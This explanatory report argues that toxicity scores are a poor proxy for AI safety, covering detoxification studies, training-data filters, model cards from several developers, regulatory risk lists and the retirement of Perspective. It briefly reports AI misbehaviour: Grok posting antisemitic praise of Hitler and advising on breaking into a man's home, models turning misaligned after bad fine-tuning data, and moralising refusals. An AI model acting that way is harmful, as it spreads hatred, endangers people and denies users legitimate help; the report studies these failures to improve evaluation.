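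In *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the toxic features instead of bypassing them. They trained a small classifier to tell toxic from non-toxic text using the model's internal activity, while training the model to make the two indistinguishable. On toxic examples from the training collection, GPT-2 small's toxicity score was 0.096 with this method and 0.151 with DPO.

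For comparison, they also adapted two methods that other researchers had designed to remove hazardous knowledge. Such methods remove whatever the training examples target, which here was toxic language. Even removing all of it would leave a model's knowledge of chemistry or computer security largely intact, unless that knowledge shared the same internal features. The three studies didn't test this directly, but they did check general language quality, which changed little after DPO.

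### Filtering out abuse or filtering out biology

Developers can also remove unwanted text before they train a model. A toxicity filter scores each document in the training data and drops those above a threshold, so it removes many abusive comments but keeps a civil paper on how viruses spread. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tested a filter for text on dual-use biology, which is knowledge that can help people develop either medicines or weapons. It reports that models trained on the filtered data knew much less about hazardous biology and were hard to retrain on it, with no noticeable loss of ability on unrelated tasks. The models could still use hazardous information if someone supplied it with the request.

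A developer could use either filter without the other. Using only the toxicity filter might produce a courteous model that has learned a great deal about pathogens. This model would score better on a toxicity test than a rude model trained with only the biology filter, even though the rude model might have learned little about pathogens and would be less useful to someone planning a biological attack.

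Removing toxic text from the training data may not be the best way to get a civil model. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) varied the amount of toxic text that models were trained on. Models trained on more of it were more toxic at first, but they represented toxicity more separately from other things, which made the toxicity easier to reduce afterwards. The advantage may disappear if there is too much toxic text. It is unknown whether the same would be true of weapons knowledge, and trying it would be riskier, because a model can't reveal a dangerous procedure it never learned.

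### One classifier as both filter and examiner

Hartmann and colleagues found 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data, and report that Google and DeepMind have done so. If a developer then uses Perspective to test the finished model, the test will miss the same kinds of harmful text that the filter missed.

Suppose a collection of a million documents includes 30,000 openly abusive ones, 10,000 full of veiled contempt and 5,000 courteous guides to fraud. The classifier flags all the openly abusive documents and nothing else. After filtering, 970,000 documents remain, of which 15,000 are harmful. Now suppose that models write each kind of text as often as it occurs in their training data. A model trained on the full collection would write harmful text 4.5% of the time, and one trained on the filtered collection about 1.5% of the time. The classifier would report a fall from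 3% to zero. (All these figures are invented.)

The filter in this example helped by removing two thirds of the harmful text. But the classifier can't detect any of the remaining third, so its score of zero is no evidence that the harmful text is all gone.

False alarms cause a similar problem. Hartmann and colleagues point out that Perspective is biased against minority groups, so filtering with it removes too much of their text. The model then has less chance to learn how these groups write, and a test with Perspective won't reveal the gap.

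The detoxification research is partly circular too. Lee and colleagues generated their toxic training examples with a classifier trained on Jigsaw's comments, then graded the result with Perspective. Yang and colleagues used the same kind of training pairs but graded with Detoxify, which was also trained on Jigsaw's data. Harm judges can have the same problem, so a developer who trains a model to satisfy one LLM judge needs a different judge, or people, to test it.

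### What a shared cause would imply

Suppose three models differ only in how readily they comply with forbidden requests. Each receives 500 requests for insults and 500 for technical help with a crime. A perfect toxicity classifier flags every insult and none of the technical answers.

| Model | Insults supplied | Technical help supplied |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 |
| C | 400 | 400 |

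Across the three models, the number of toxic answers perfectly predicts the number of dangerous ones, because both depend on how readily the model complies. Within model C, however, none of the 400 toxic answers is among the 400 dangerous ones, and the correlation between toxicity and danger over its 1,000 answers is −0.67. Anyone who used low toxicity scores to pick out model C's safe answers would pick all 400 dangerous ones. Assuming that a correlation between groups also holds for individuals is a mistake statisticians call the ecological fallacy.

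The correlation between models is also easy to break. If C's developer adds a filter that blocks toxic answers, the model's toxicity rate falls to zero, but it still supplies all 400 pieces of technical help. Ordinary detoxification can have the same result if it discourages insults without changing how readily the model complies in general. The toxicity rate is therefore least reliable as a proxy for danger when a developer has worked directly on lowering it.

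Because offensive language and dangerous compliance can share a cause, an unexpected rise in toxicity is worth investigating. If a model begins to insult people after training on car-repair advice, its developer has good reason to check whether it has also become more willing to help with crime. A stable toxicity rate is much weaker evidence that compliance is unchanged, since harmful compliance can rise sharply while toxicity hardly changes.

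Measuring the toxic persona feature may work better than measuring one of the symptoms it causes. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples into otherwise good training data, the feature became noticeably more active with only 5% bad data, while the models still scored zero for misalignment. Misbehaviour appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. Developers could therefore use the feature as an early warning that a model is changing, although it would not identify which of the model's answers are dangerous.

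## 2025 and 2026: how safety reports treat offensiveness and dangerous capability

In 2023, OpenAI listed GPT-4's low toxicity rate among its safety improvements. Anthropic's and Google's 2026 reports have no section on toxicity. Both companies test how often a model complies with prohibited requests and, separately, how much it could help with weapons or hacking. Google also reports on "tone", which is different from toxicity.

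### Three developers' reports

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) is a model card, a short document about a model's uses, limitations and test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 serves the same purpose but is more than 200 pages long. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) covers gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models built from its earlier gpt-oss models, which have their own card from August 2025.

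| Developer and models | Offensiveness | Prohibited requests | Biological and cyber capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tone | Automated tests against its content policies | Separate assessment |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | No section on toxicity or tone, but tests for bias | Tests with single requests and with longer conversations | Separate sections |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss and gpt-oss-safeguard | Hate is one category of disallowed content | Tests for disallowed content and jailbreaks | Separate tests of gpt-oss |

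None of the measures in the second column shows how often a model uses rude language in ordinary conversation. OpenAI's hate category, for example, tests whether a model will write hateful text when a user tries to make it do so.

For its biological and cyber tests, OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in both fields, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can do the same. The retrained model still fell short of the capability level OpenAI calls "high". Refusal rates are less informative for open-weight models, since users can also retrain them to refuse less.

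Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic judges that Mythos could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, though it could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Both versions would probably score about the same on a toxicity test, because the safeguards block subjects rather than rude words.

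Anthropic kept this division for its next models. The outline in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on the November system card, again has separate parts for biological threats, cyber, and harmlessness.

### What Google means by tone

In three model cards from February to August 2026, Google described its tone test as measuring the "objective tone of model refusal". In the September card for Gemini 3.8 Flash, it replaced "refusal" with "responses". According to a footnote, a higher score means better tone on sensitive topics, but the card doesn't define "objective" or explain the change in wording.

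The earlier wording covers only refusals, so a model that refused politely but insulted people while answering their questions could still have scored well. Dangerous answers would not have counted either. The new wording may include them, but dry, factual instructions for a weapon could presumably get the top score for objectivity.

A refusal can also do badly on tone without being toxic. The moralising refusals that Li and colleagues found are hardly objective, but Perspective would probably give most of them low toxicity scores.

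Google reports the results as changes from the previous model. These are the changes in percentage points in Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and the 3.8 Flash card:

| Test | 3.6 Flash, July | 3.7 Flash, August | 3.8 Flash, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content safety, text (lower is better) | −1.35 | +1.17 | −0.4 |
| Content safety, several languages (lower is better) | −5.45 | −0.48 | +5.4 |
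| Tone (higher is better) | −3.31 | −0.47 | +0.2 |

In July, content safety improved while tone got worse. Google DeepMind said the decline in tone "does not impact the overall safety of the model", which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's 2023 decision to list toxicity as a safety metric. In September, tone improved slightly while content safety across languages got worse. Three updates are too few to show how the two properties are related, but Google clearly doesn't treat one as a measure of the other.

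The cards don't include absolute rates, so the rise of 5.4 points could be from 1% to 6.4% or from 30% to 35.4%. The changes reported in different cards can't be meaningfully added together, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that results in different cards aren't directly comparable. Google's staff also reviewed the flagged answers by hand and found that the losses were overwhelmingly false alarms or not egregious.

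### Capability moved while tone hardly did

Google assesses the most severe risks under a separate policy, its Frontier Safety Framework. For each risk, it sets a critical capability level and a lower alert threshold as an early warning. The critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks concerns uplift. In its 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google DeepMind says it looked for scenarios in which the model could give "threat actors meaningful uplift", and calls its estimates of the resulting harm highly uncertain because there are so few past cases.

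Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the model was below the CBRN alert threshold in February. By August, Gemini 3.7 Flash had reached it. Experts who tested 3.7 Flash found a modest gain over using the web, and some obtained accurate, usable information for every stage of both test scenarios. But the experts' average results were modest, and they had to steer the model explicitly to get certain details, so Google DeepMind judged it below the critical level.

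Google's April update to the framework may explain part of the change. Even so, the August card reports both a biological early warning and a 0.47-point decline in tone, and the tone result alone would have given a reader no hint of the warning. Google relied largely on the August findings for Gemini 3.8 Flash, after concluding that the newer model had no meaningful new capabilities in these fields.

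### How official documents divide the risks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists 12 risks in its *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use generative AI. The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* of July 2025 gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to the most advanced models and names four risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control over the AI, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

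| Output | NIST profile | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| A hateful post about a minority | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | None of the four |
| Advice on committing a burglary | Dangerous, violent or hateful content | None of the four |
| Help with making a biological weapon | CBRN information or capabilities | CBRN |
| Help with a large, sophisticated cyberattack | Information security | Cyber offence |

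Both documents separate weapons and cyberattacks from offensive language. But NIST puts hateful text and advice on ordinary crime in the same category, so a single score for that category would mix offensiveness with dangerous assistance.

The EU's four named risks don't include offensive language, so a developer could test for all of them without a toxicity classifier. Signatories also have to look for other risks on a comparable scale, including risks to fundamental rights. A chatbot spreading hatred to millions of people might be one of these.

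Anthropic lists the EU code among the rules its compliance framework covers, and its system card includes tests relevant to all four risks. The code probably isn't why Anthropic started these tests, because it was already testing for biological risk before the code existed.

### Perspective in 241 papers

Academic papers separate toxicity from safety less consistently. Of the 241 papers in their survey, Hartmann and colleagues classed 18 as critiques of Perspective and sorted the other 223 by use:

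| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---|
| Testing Perspective itself against other classifiers or labels | 83 |
| Evaluating language models | 61 |
| Measuring online discussion | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |

Some of these papers use a toxicity score to study hate speech, political incivility or safety without acknowledging the mismatch. Hartmann and colleagues don't say how many, and the two examples they cite are studies of online discussion. The survey therefore shows that Perspective was common in language-model research, but not how often researchers mistook its score for a measure of safety. Many of the 61 papers may have used it only to measure how toxic a model was.

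A toxicity classifier can perform poorly even when it is used to detect something slightly different, such as political incivility, which is much closer to toxicity than help with a weapon is. Hartmann and colleagues cite a study of tweets by members of the US Congress in which Perspective's F1 for political incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

### A toxicity test inside a safety score

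Toxicity also remains part of some overall safety scores. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025) describes a platform with more than 40 tests in eight groups and applies it to over 50 language models. The group called "safety alignment" has six tests. Five use prompts connected with harmful requests or content moderation, and the sixth uses Perspective to score answers to 946 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts. The platform averages the results into one score for the group.

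An average like this can hide a failure. Suppose a developer retrains a chatbot to be more polite and tests it on 1,000 provocative remarks and 1,000 dangerous requests, with these made-up results:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Civil replies to provocative remarks | 80% | 98% |
| Dangerous requests refused | 95% | 80% |
| Average | 87.5% | 89% |

The average rises by 1.5 points, although the chatbot now complies with 200 dangerous requests instead of 50. A customer who compared only the averages would choose the more dangerous version.

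In general, if $c$ is the share of civil replies, $r$ is the share of dangerous requests refused, and civility has weight $w$, the score and its change are

$$S = wc + (1-w)r \qquad \Delta S = w\,\Delta c + (1-w)\,\Delta r$$

If a combined score weights civility and refusals equally, any gain in civility cancels an equally large fall in refusals. Giving civility a smaller weight helps, but the score can still rise when refusals fall for only one kind of danger. In an equally weighted average of six tests, the 18-point gain in civility adds 3 points, and a 15-point fall in refusals on a weapons test subtracts 2.5. If the other four results stay the same, the average rises by half a point.

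Deniz and colleagues also report each test separately, so an aiXamine user who checks the individual results could spot the fall. Readers are more likely to miss it when a ranking or sales brochure gives only the average.

Leaving toxicity out of a combined score wouldn't remove the problem, because better results on one danger can offset worse results on another. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that in longer conversations the model handled biological weapons better than Claude Opus 5, but handled surveillance and tracking worse, as well as influence operations (covert campaigns to sway opinion). Anthropic calls overall performance in this part of the card "broadly comparable" to that of Opus 5. That is a fair summary, but it leaves out the decline on surveillance and tracking, which matters to someone worried about stalkers. Google's content safety figure may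 hide similar shifts, because its model cards combine the policy results for text into one number. Google (2026) lists child safety, dangerous content, sexual content and medical information among the subjects of those policies.

Setting a separate minimum for each property prevents this kind of cancellation. If the chatbot in the example had to reach 90% on both tests, it would fail before the retraining because of its rudeness and afterwards because of its compliance. Google has such a rule for child safety, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had to meet a set of launch thresholds before release. The minimums can differ, because a chatbot that is rude in one reply out of ten might be tolerable, but one that helps with one weapons request out of ten would not be.

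### Abuse is a harm of its own

Toxicity should be measured separately because abuse harms people whether or not it helps anyone commit a crime. Hartmann and colleagues say the effects of online abuse include the suppression of marginalised voices, worse mental health and violence against marginalised groups. A chatbot that insults a grieving customer fails that customer, even if it would never explain how to make a weapon.

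In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic messages on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The posts did harm by spreading hatred of Jews, but they gave nobody technical help, and a test of the model's knowledge of biology or hacking would not have predicted them.

Perspective would probably have caught some of the posts and missed others. Grok also commented on a woman's Jewish-sounding surname with "every damn time", an antisemitic catchphrase that contains no slur. Hartmann and colleagues cite research finding that Perspective detected antisemitism only at a very basic level.

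When xAI apologised, it blamed an update to the software around the model, which was live for 16 hours and gave Grok outdated instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Some of those posts were extremist. If this account is right, xAI would have needed to monitor Grok's posts as well as test the model before release.

Offensive and dangerous output appeared together in this case. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Grok also gave users advice on breaking into a named man's home and assaulting him. The antisemitic posts were a good reason to check what else the update had changed, though they didn't prove that Grok would give such advice.

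### After 31 December 2026

Researchers who measure toxicity will not be able to use Perspective from January 2027. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access or higher usage limits in February 2026. In its notice, Jigsaw attributes the closure to more capable AI and less demand for a standalone tool of this kind. It is not offering direct help with moving to another service.

Hartmann and colleagues find faults in each of the obvious replacements for Perspective. Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's idea of toxicity from its training data, and it covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's 18. OpenAI can change the model behind its moderation tool without changing the tool's name, so old and new scores could again fail to match. Llama Guard takes its definition of harmful content from written instructions, so two researchers with different instructions may measure different things.

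They recommend human labels where possible, or open-weight classifiers whose scores have been checked against real frequencies. Researchers who use an LLM judge for toxicity should publish its settings and instructions. Perspective scored an abusive Hindi word 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97, so a replacement needs separate checks in every language it supports.

Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets to preserve some of the record. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where it differs from Perspective. But they won't be able to get Perspective scores for the answers of models released after the service closes, so they can't compare a 2027 chatbot with Gopher on the original scale.
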